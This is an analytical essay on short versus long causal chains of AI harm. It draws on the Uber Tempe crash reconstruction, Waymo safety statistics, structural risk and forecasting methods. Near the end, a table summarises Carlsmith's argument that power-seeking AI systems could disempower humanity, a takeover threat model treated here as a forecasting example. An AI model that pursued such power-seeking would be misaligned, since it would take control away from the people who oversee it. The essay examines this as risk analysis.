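# Direct harms from a single machine decision and harms through long causal chains: why the second kind is harder to analyse

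## What makes a chain of harm short or long

Machines that make decisions, including artificial intelligence (AI) systems, can harm people through short or long chains of events. In the shortest, a single wrong output injures somebody within seconds. In the longest, a system does exactly what its makers intended, people and governments adjust to its existence, and harm comes years later through choices in which the machine has no part. Immediate harm is usually much easier to analyse. Whether the length of the chain explains this depends on what "length" means, because long chains also tend to unfold slowly, involve many people and have causes that interact.

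### Two sketches

An automated car approaches a pedestrian at night. The software fails to recognise her, so the car does not brake and hits her. Little can change the outcome between the decision and the injury. She might jump clear, or a human at the wheel might react in time, but they have only about a second. An investigator who arrives the next morning knows to start with the sensor data and the software's response to it.

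Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a different route, through nuclear strategy. Deterrence depends on each nuclear state's ability to strike back after a first attack. If AI makes surveillance data much easier to collect and process, one state may learn to track missiles and submarines that its rival had thought safe. The rival then has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. Suppose the crisis comes years later, over something unrelated, and the rival escalates. No AI system malfunctioned or was misused, and the fighting itself may involve no AI. In their view, AI would still have raised the risk of nuclear war, though they leave open how plausible the scenario is.

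### Causes, counterfactuals and links

A causal chain is a sequence of events in which each helps cause the next, and a link is the step from one event to the next. Claims about links are mostly what philosophers call counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if some event had been different. For example, saying that a car's failure to brake killed a pedestrian means she would have lived if the car had braked.

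Lawyers use this idea in the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which explains when companies must report serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, adopts roughly this test and adds that causation may be indirect. In one example, an AI system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the reading and makes the wrong decision, and the patient is harmed. This chain has two links, one from the system to the doctor and one from the doctor to the patient, and the doctor could have broken it.

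The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates a well-known weakness of the but-for test with two assassins. Both take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him; the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but would have shot if she had not. The dictator would have died either way, so by the but-for test she did not cause his death. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis avoided this problem by testing each link between her taking aim and the death. Her bullet would not have been in the air if she had not taken aim, and once the other assassin had stood down, the death depended on that bullet. For Lewis, one event causes another if a chain of such dependences connects them.

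On this definition, the first event in a causal chain always causes the last, which is hard to accept in some cases. In an example by Douglas Ehring, someone puts potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the purple flame ignites something nearby. Each link looks sound, yet the salts do not seem to have caused the ignition. L. A. Paul replies that the links do not connect, because the salts explain the flame's colour, while the ignition depended on the flame touching the material. Philosophers have not settled the general question, but in practice checking each link separately is not quite enough to check the chain. In the nuclear sketch, an analyst could show that AI improved the tracking of submarines, and that fear for its submarines drove the rival to escalate, and still be wrong about AI's role if the fear came from an ordinary spy.

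In most real chains, the last event might still have happened without the first. Lewis allowed for this with a looser version, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would have been much less likely without it. It would be hard to support a stronger claim than that from the nuclear sketch.

Confounders and feedback further complicate the analysis. A confounder is an outside factor that influences both a supposed cause and its supposed effect, which can make them look linked. Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, consider a person who becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, the isolation may have led the person to the assistant, or each may be increasing the other. A bereavement could also have caused both the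 isolation and the use of the assistant, with the assistant contributing nothing to the isolation. The order of events cannot show which explanation is correct, and Li and colleagues call for repeated observations and suitable comparisons.

### Length, and what usually comes with it

The most useful measure of a chain's length is the number of events after the machine's decision at which something else could have changed the outcome. Counting every event would not work, because an analyst can divide any process into as many events as they like. A bullet's flight, for example, passes through countless positions but adds nothing to the length if nothing can stop or turn the bullet. By this measure, the car's chain has a length of one or two (the pedestrian's leap and the driver's reaction). The nuclear chain has a length of at least four, because the rival might never have learnt of the tracking,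 it might have found new ways to hide its forces, the crisis might not have broken out, and the leaders might have held back. Two analysts could easily disagree about the exact numbers, but they would still agree that the car crash is a short-chain harm, whose outcome depends on few or no further events, and that the war is a long-chain harm, whose outcome depends on many.

Delay is the feature of a causal chain that people most easily mistake for its length. The law of armed conflict illustrates the difference, because one of its tests counts causal steps. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2009 guidance, interprets "direct" to mean that the harm follows "in one causal step". The test does not depend on how much time passes. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) point out in *Direct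 Causation in International Humanitarian Law* that someone who lays a mine or sets a booby trap causes the harm directly, however long the device lies waiting. Even if the victim's footstep counts as a further event, the chain is still short when the delay lasts years.

The number of people who make decisions along a chain is also separate from the number of steps in it. Saito and colleagues imagine a volunteer hacker who gives a team of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) a broad goal and then steps back. A planning agent divides up the work, other agents find and exploit weaknesses, and the damage comes after many steps without any further human choice. The misread scan involves fewer steps, but one of them is a doctor's judgement. This matters because the doctor can refuse to follow the machine, and other people can blame her if she follows it.

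Contributing causes act side by side, whereas the links of a chain follow one another, so a short chain can still involve many people. The ICRC's example is a drone strike, which may need computer specialists to fly the aircraft, people to illuminate the target, radio operators and a commander. Only a few of them do anything that would cause the harm alone. In the extreme case, a harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents work together, calls this diffuse causation. Better records can help when the log has gaps or when a decisive step exists but is hard to identify, but not when there was no decisive step to find.

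One user and one chatbot are enough to form a feedback loop, in which each reply shapes the next question. Counting the links in a loop is of little use to an analyst because the same kinds of event keep recurring. The analyst needs to know whether each round amplifies or dampens the last. Li and colleagues note that a later response can correct an earlier mistake, so a loop need not get worse.

The main difficulties with long-chain harms each turn largely on one of these five features.

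| Feature | What to count | Difficulty that turns mainly on it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Later events at which the outcome was still open | A forecast has to get all of them right, and the trace of the first event fades |
| Delay | Time between the decision and the harm | Records disappear and circumstances change |
| Deciders | People whose choices the harm passed through | Blame and liability may shift to someone who acted later |
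| Contributing causes | Causes that act side by side | No single step may be decisive |
| Feedback | Effects that act back on their causes | Cause and effect are hard to tell apart, and small changes can grow |

If most of the difficulty comes from the lower four rows, a chain's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. A short chain with a hundred contributors would be hard, and a long one made of well-recorded mechanical steps might be easy.

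### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers have mostly classified AI risks by criteria other than the length of the causal chain. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019, the prevailing division was between misuse, in which people use AI unethically and often maliciously, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. They objected that both categories tend to draw attention to the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step too, through ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the guilty. They argued that the chain is often much longer and offers many more places to intervene.

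The two categories miss structural risk, which a technology creates by changing the incentives and conditions under which people act, without any malfunction or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate it with European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a state had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this pressure helped to bring on a war that many participants entered for defensive reasons, although the trains ran as intended. Historians and political scientists still dispute how much the railways mattered, which shows how long a question about a long causal chain can stay open.

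The argument rests on counterfactuals. An analyst of misuse asks what would have happened if a malicious person had lacked the motive or the means, and an analyst of accidents asks what would have happened if an engineer had been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a colleague add that many people might set off the avalanche, and preventing it by watching individuals would mean stopping every one of them. This is the problem of the second assassin, but with many more people. If another hiker would soon have set off the avalanche anyway, the slope counts as a cause under the but-for test, but no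 individual hiker does.

Whittlestone treats structure as a way of looking at risks rather than a separate class of them. An accident can have structural causes, as the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018 did, and so can misuse. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural. David Krueger does give a rough estimate in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), calling the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk to humanity's survival or long-term future) structural in the way climate change is. Whittlestone's caution seems right, since some incentive contributes to nearly every harm, but one can still ask how much a given risk would fall if the incentives changed. A harm with structural causes can also have a short causal chain. In the Uber crash, the chain from decision to death was short, and the commercial pressures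 came earlier.

A third category has since joined the original two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A single risk may belong to several categories in the report.

### Six mechanisms in the incident records

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Hoffmann (2025) divides harms more finely, into six mechanisms, using cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Three are intentional: harm by design, where developers build a system to do damage; misuse against the developers' intentions; and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, such as errors and biased outputs; failures of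 human oversight, where the person supervising a system does not catch its mistake; and integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used.

In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. This does not show that harms through long chains are rare, because her method requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, and the database depends on journalists, who favour striking events. Hoffmann notes that some harms never appear as discrete incidents, including the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

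Integration harm comes closest to the long-chain end, but one of her cases shows that such harm can be detected. Chicago's police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, in 2016. Over the next six years it led to about 70 dispatches a day. Officers checking on possible shots were unavailable for emergency calls, so police reached callers later and were less likely to make an arrest. Studying a single alert could not have revealed this, but a 2024 evaluation established it by examining police work over the whole period.

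### The claim in three parts

The claim that long-chain harms are harder to analyse than short-chain harms combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Long-chain harms are harder to forecast. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede this about their own approach when they write that the impact of technological change is very hard to predict. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of forecast for both kinds of harm, however, because nobody can predict which car will crash on which evening either, though engineers can often estimate how frequently such crashes will happen.

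Attribution means establishing which event, agent or organisation caused a given harm. Li and colleagues give reasons to expect this to be difficult when harm accumulates through repeated use. An investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a gradual shift in someone's confidence or reliance may leave no equally clear record. People also bring their own beliefs and troubles to the machine, and researchers have to choose what to measure, for how long and against what baseline.

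In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) discuss a Canadian tribunal's award of C$812 to Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. They argue that he could win because the harm was discrete, the victim was identifiable, the causation was "single-threaded" and a competent forum was available. Of these conditions, only single-threaded causation concerns the shape of the causal chain, and a single-threaded chain can still be long.

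One of these claims can also be false when another is true. The slower emergency response in Chicago was an unintended side effect, but evaluators still traced it.

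## How a harm from one machine decision is reconstructed

The automated car in the opening sketch has a real counterpart. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. An employee sat at the wheel and was supposed to take over if needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings twenty months later in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

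### The last six seconds

The car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, about 350 feet ahead. The software then had to label her as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other" and predict her path. It based the prediction on the usual goal of an object with that label and on the object's previous positions. Whenever the label changed, however, the software discarded those positions and started again. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB obtained a log of what followed.

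| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
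| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until the last moments the software predicted that she would either stay still or move along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and the system registered an emergency.

The car still did not brake, because Uber's engineers had programmed the system to wait one second whenever an emergency called for very hard braking. They worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the software would check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. When the second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could not prevent the collision within Uber's braking limit of about 0.7 g (the car could have braked at 0.92 g on that road).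 Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if this would avoid a crash, not to make one less severe, so it then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

Volvo's emergency braking was off as well. Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. The operator was the only remaining safeguard. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards her phone from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and she braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

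### Changing one thing at a time

A log gives only the order of events. Finding causes takes counterfactuals, and in Tempe investigators could test those with measurements.

The NTSB calculated whether the human operator could have braked in time. It counted from 3.9 seconds before impact, when the road straightened and the woman had just entered the next lane. The radar had detected her earlier, but the board did not assume that a careful driver would have done so, because the car was then leaving a curve, where drivers tend to watch their own lane. Braking tests at the site showed that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of the road straightening would have stopped short of her. The board concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond, whereas the actual operator had about one.

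Other reconstructions tested a different braking system or newer software. Volvo simulated its factory braking system against 20 versions of the woman's walk, with slightly different speeds and angles. With no help from a driver, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 at a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Uber replayed the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided her. Uber had changed several things by then, so the replay does not show which change mattered most.

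The log also shows that removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the collision, because the car was already too close to stop within Uber's braking limit when the delay began. Uber would also have had to raise the limit, or the software would have had to predict her path sooner. Earlier braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact, which greatly affects how badly a pedestrian is hurt.

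Investigators could be this precise partly because everything after the radar's first detection happened in less than six seconds on one stretch of road, which left few other influences to consider. They could vary a single decision, such as whether the car braked, and hold the rest of the scene fixed. They also had no competing explanation of the woman's death to rule out, since nobody disputed that she died at the scene of blunt force injuries.

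The record was also unusually complete. Volvo's control modules and Uber's system had each logged the car's movements, and the two logs matched. The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had registered no input from her, and her video service account had been streaming a television show for the entire trip. Investigators still had to check the record, because the dashboard video was misleading. In it, the woman emerges from darkness only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. The road was still there, so investigators could test what a driver would have seen. Four days later, at about the same time of night, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet away. The street lighting was much better than it looked in the video.

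The NTSB could not determine whether the gradual slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel. It also could not determine whether the woman had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to stop. Neither uncertainty affects the conclusion that timely braking would have saved her.

### From one crash to a failure rate

Even a perfect reconstruction of one crash cannot show how often such crashes happen. To estimate that, analysts need many comparable decisions and a count of those that went wrong. Driving provides both, because a car makes similar decisions on every trip and a collision is obvious immediately.

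The hardest case is a record with no failures, because a failure rate of zero is rarely believable. If no failure occurs in *N* independent trials, statisticians use the rule of three to put the true rate below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the probability of *N* successes is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which for small *p* is close to e^(−*pN*). This is about 5% when *pN* is 3, so any rate above 3/*N* would produce a record with no failures less than 5% of the time.

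The Tempe operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. In a statement, the NTSB's vice chairman described these trips as successful and saw them as a reason for her complacency. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 4%. The record would be almost worthless as evidence of safety, even though it would feel reassuring to the operator.

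Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a far longer record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and it lists no crash with a serious or fatal injury in three of its five areas. The rule works for miles as well as trips if crashes occur independently and at a steady rate. The table shows the result for Waymo's mileage beside Waymo's estimate for human drivers in the same area, with rates per million miles.

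| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate (3/*N*) | Human rate | Chance of a clean record at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 | Below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, the clean record is strong evidence that the cars are in fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Atlanta record is not strong evidence of this, because average human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance and could have had none by luck. Waymo would need about 13.6 million miles there without a serious crash to bring the bound down to the human rate. In Austin, the bound is only slightly below the human rate. Waymo's own confidence intervals allow for error in both directions, which in effect replaces the 3 with about 3.7, and with that change the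 Austin bound is no longer below the human rate.

Looking only at areas with clean records would be misleading, because some areas will look perfect by chance. Across all five areas, Waymo's figures imply about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. These calculations also assume that the crash counts are final and that the miles are identical trials, and both assumptions are doubtful. Waymo takes the severity of injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown when it cannot obtain a report, so an area's count of zero may later rise. A software update may introduce a fault that no earlier mile could have revealed, and a million miles in which no pedestrian steps into the road at night are little evidence of what the car would do if one did. Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

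An outside comparison avoids some of the problems of relying on a company's own analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The main difficulty was counting comparable crashes, because companies must report even minor contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers never report many of their scrapes. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crash reports, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates to between July 2021 and December 2024, and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would probably have reported to the police.

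Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, according to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication. Human drivers covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Smart Cities Dive reports rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. With 64 crashes, chance could plausibly put Waymo's rate anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.6, still below the human rate.

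The average combines very different results from different cities. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study counts every crash involving a Waymo car, including those that somebody else caused. It covers only Waymo because the company's competitors do not have to disclose their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Its method can therefore include every company, but it cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often.

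A more basic objection, made by critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), is that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so much of Waymo's advantage may come from modern automatic braking. This does not make the figures wrong, because Waymo describes its comparison as measuring the effect on the status quo. But a passenger who would otherwise have driven a new car, sober and alert, needs a different comparison. A crash rate, like a reconstruction, depends on which counterfactual someone chooses.

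### Where investigators stop

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than the machine's failure to brake. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate precautions against their complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also named the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

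Uber originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. About five months before the crash, it cut this to one, after a new tablet had made the recording easier. The company had no safety division, and its head of operations, who lacked experience in safety management, also served as safety manager. Supervisors could watch video of the operators but rarely did. In the checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking Uber's phone policy, and the company dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. The board did not include commercial pressure in its findings, though outsiders often cite it. The closest it comes is reporting Uber's statement that using one operator per car allowed it to run more test cars.

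If all this belongs to the explanation, the "single machine decision" may be partly a product of where people stop looking. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, made the general argument in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990). An investigator works backwards from the harm, and every cause has causes of its own, so nothing in the events marks the place to stop. Rasmussen argued that investigators follow stop rules in practice. They stop when they run out of information, when they reach a familiar kind of abnormal event that seems to explain the accident, or when they find something they know how to fix. The stopping point depends on the purpose of the inquiry, so people trying to understand the accident, allocate blame or prevent the next one may all trace the same events and settle on different causes.

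Tempe fits this account well. The NTSB learned almost nothing about the woman's movements earlier that day, and that line of inquiry ended there. A driver looking at a phone is one of the most familiar explanations for a crash. The board's job is to recommend improvements, not to assign fault, and it traced the history back as far as organisations that could act on a recommendation: Uber, Arizona, the federal regulator and an association of state vehicle officials. A court has other purposes and may stop elsewhere, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it divided responsibility for a fatal Tesla Autopilot crash between the driver and the company. Some accident theorists would study how the parts of the system interacted instead of searching for a starting point.

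Rasmussen's argument undermines any claim to have found *the* cause of the crash. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that the crash was easy to analyse, because the history before a decision does not lengthen the causal chain that follows it. Investigators who blamed the regulator and those who blamed the operator would use the same log of the same six seconds, and they would agree that the car did not brake in time and that braking would have saved the woman.

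The NTSB's evidence also gets weaker for causes further back in the chain. There are simulations and track tests for the car's brakes. There is a sensible argument that a second operator might have spotted the danger or kept the first operator off her phone just by being there, but nobody could rerun the evening with two people in the car. The board also concludes that the safety culture "created conditions" that contributed to the distraction, which is probably right but much harder to test. Some of the difficulty comes from having to predict how people would have behaved, not just from the number of steps.

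Whether a harm is short-chain depends on which decision the analysis starts from, so an analyst who uses the term should name that decision. The woman's death is a short-chain harm if the analysis starts from the software's failure to brake. The chain is much longer if it starts from Uber's decision to remove the second operator, because after that decision supervisors might have checked the videos, the operator might have watched the road, and the woman might have crossed somewhere else.

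Some of the causes of a machine's decision are inside the machine. The NTSB was able to explain why the software mispredicted the woman's path, because engineers had written the rules that discarded her previous positions. It does not explain why the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other" before settling for a while on "bicycle". Developers commonly use neural networks for such labelling, and a network's behaviour comes from a very large number of values adjusted in training, not from written rules that an investigator could look up. Engineers may never find a satisfying reason for a particular label, but they can still feed the recorded sensor data into a copy of the system, correct the label, and see whether the car stops.

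## Why long chains are hard to forecast

Waymo can estimate its crash rate from records of past crashes, but analysts have no such record of wars caused by AI-assisted submarine tracking. To forecast a harm with no precedent, they usually split the causal chain into steps, estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates. Engineers have used this method on machines for decades, but it is much less reliable when the steps are poorly understood or depend on people.

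### Event trees and fault trees

Engineers analyse long chains of events with a method called probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate how likely different sequences of events are to damage a reactor core. Analysts do much of this work using two kinds of diagram.

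An event tree starts from one event and branches wherever more than one thing could happen next. In a simplified version of the Tempe crash, the starting event is a pedestrian walking into the road at night. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software fails to brake 1 time in 100, that the operator then fails to notice the pedestrian 1 time in 10, and that the factory emergency brakes then fail 1 time in 10. The branch that ends in a collision has a probability of 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000.

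To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the harm, such as a collision, and works backwards to what would have to happen first. If several failures must all occur, they meet at an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one of them would be enough, they meet at an OR gate, and the analyst adds their probabilities when these are small. (For two independent failures with probabilities *p* and *q*, the exact figure is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).) A collision happens only if the software, the operator and the factory brakes all fail, so these failures meet at an AND gate. The factory brakes fail if they develop a fault or if somebody has switched them off, so these causes meet at an OR gate. Anyone who drew the tree beforehand would have seen that switching off the factory brakes, as Uber did, made their failure certain and, in this example, made a collision ten times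 as likely.

Multiplication gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The failure rate of alert drivers in ordinary cars would have been a poor estimate of the operator's failure rate in Tempe. The software had handled dozens of trips, which had probably made her less watchful, so the reliability of one safeguard weakened another.

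### How errors grow

The nuclear sketch has five links, counting the tracking itself: a state learns to track its rival's submarines, the rival finds out, the rival fails to hide them again, a crisis breaks out, and the rival's leaders escalate. Suppose a forecaster gives each link a probability of 20%, taking the earlier ones as given. The product is 0.032%, or about 1 in 3,000. If every true probability is double the estimate, the product is about 1%. If every one is half the estimate, it is 1 in 100,000. A fairly modest error in each link, a factor of two either way, therefore makes the answer uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

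If the estimate for each of *n* links may be wrong by a factor of 2, the product may be wrong by a factor of 2^*n* when all the errors point the same way. Independent errors partly cancel, so the product is then typically wrong by a factor of about 2^√*n*. This is because logarithms turn the product into a sum, in which each error is a step of fixed size up or down, and *n* random steps typically end about √*n* steps from the start.

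Real errors probably fall between these cases, because a forecaster who thinks political leaders are reckless will overestimate several links at once. If the errors on each pair of links have correlation *ρ*, the exponent √*n* becomes √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*). The table gives the factor by which the product is likely to be wrong.

| Links | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 | All errors in the same direction |
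|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 15 | 32 |
| 10 | 9 | 170 | 1,024 |

These figures apply to chains of fairly unlikely steps. A link that the forecaster puts at 80% cannot be twice as likely as that.

Long-chain harms are hard to forecast because many of their links are one-off political or social decisions, for which nobody has a failure rate. A chain's length adds little error when its links are well known. If an engineer knows each of ten probabilities to within 5%, their product will typically be off by about 17% and at worst by about 63%. Forecasters of long-chain harms also get little chance to improve. Someone predicting next year's car crashes can check the result in a year, but someone predicting the effect of AI on nuclear war may wait decades for a single result to learn from.

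### Branching

A chain is only one of the ways events could unfold. If each step has three possible continuations, six steps give 3^6, or 729, possible paths. The total risk is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in harm. Suppose the 729 paths are equally likely and 73 of them end in harm, so the true risk is 10%. An analyst who thinks of only 20 harmful paths, and estimates the probability of each one perfectly, will report a risk of 2.7%. Every harmful path the analyst leaves out lowers the estimate, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps.

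Branching does not always prevent a forecast, however. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that people can make specific forecasts about some large questions, such as whether the economy will be bigger or the climate hotter. These forecasts span at least as many events as the nuclear sketch, but most paths lead to the same outcome. If 700 of the 729 paths ended in the same outcome, a forecaster could predict it with confidence without knowing which path the world would take. A long chain is hard to forecast mainly when the harm occurs on only a few of the paths.

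### Carlsmith's estimate and the multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith's report is one of the best-known attempts to estimate the probability of harm through a long causal chain. He estimated how likely it is that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

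| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they will not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
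| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the result, about 5%, in 2021, and by May 2022 had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Using low and high probabilities for the premises, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of every premise (with the last capped at 100%) raises the total to about 13%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to about 1.6%. Carlsmith says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

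Errors in such estimates can go either way, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the method tends to make things look too unlikely. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The Alignment Forum entry *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The entry acknowledges that the original 2% may have been reasonable. The likelier mistake was to assume that a candidate who had already passed four stages against expectations would still have only an even chance at the next.

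Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's full account of why people go wrong when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They fail to take the earlier stages as given, or they try to but change their minds less than they would if they saw those stages happen. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can drive almost any estimate towards zero. For example, seven stages at 50% each give less than 1%. Yudkowsky advises against using the method at all.

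Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an egregious example. Kaufman replied that his probabilities had been conditional and that he knew of only one realistic route to revival. He added that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will complete a series of steps by multiplying the share expected to complete each one, and that in his experience this works much better than guessing the total. But businesses can measure each step on thousands of people, so their success is weak evidence that the method works for chains that have never happened. Kaufman agreed that it is very hard to imagine having watched the earlier stages come true, and took this as a reason to trust such predictions less.

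Carlsmith anticipated most of these objections. His probabilities are conditional, and he treats the result as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises. To check whether the number of steps was affecting the answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits this is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also notes that using fewer premises has the opposite risk, since one broad premise can hide several things that all have to happen.

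Forecasters can make the opposite error when they add up alternative routes to an event. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating each of many routes can make the event look far too likely. Twenty mutually exclusive routes at 2% each add up to 40%, but if the true figure for each is 0.5%, the total is 10%.

Yudkowsky's criticism is best taken as a list of mistakes to check for. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and leaving the steps unlisted does not make them more likely to happen. But his point about conditioning matters when updating a forecast. Someone who now thinks Carlsmith's first two premises have come true can drop them and multiply the probabilities of the other four, which gives about 10%. But how soon the first two came true, and through which technical methods, is also evidence about the other four, so their old probabilities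 may no longer be right.

### When people react

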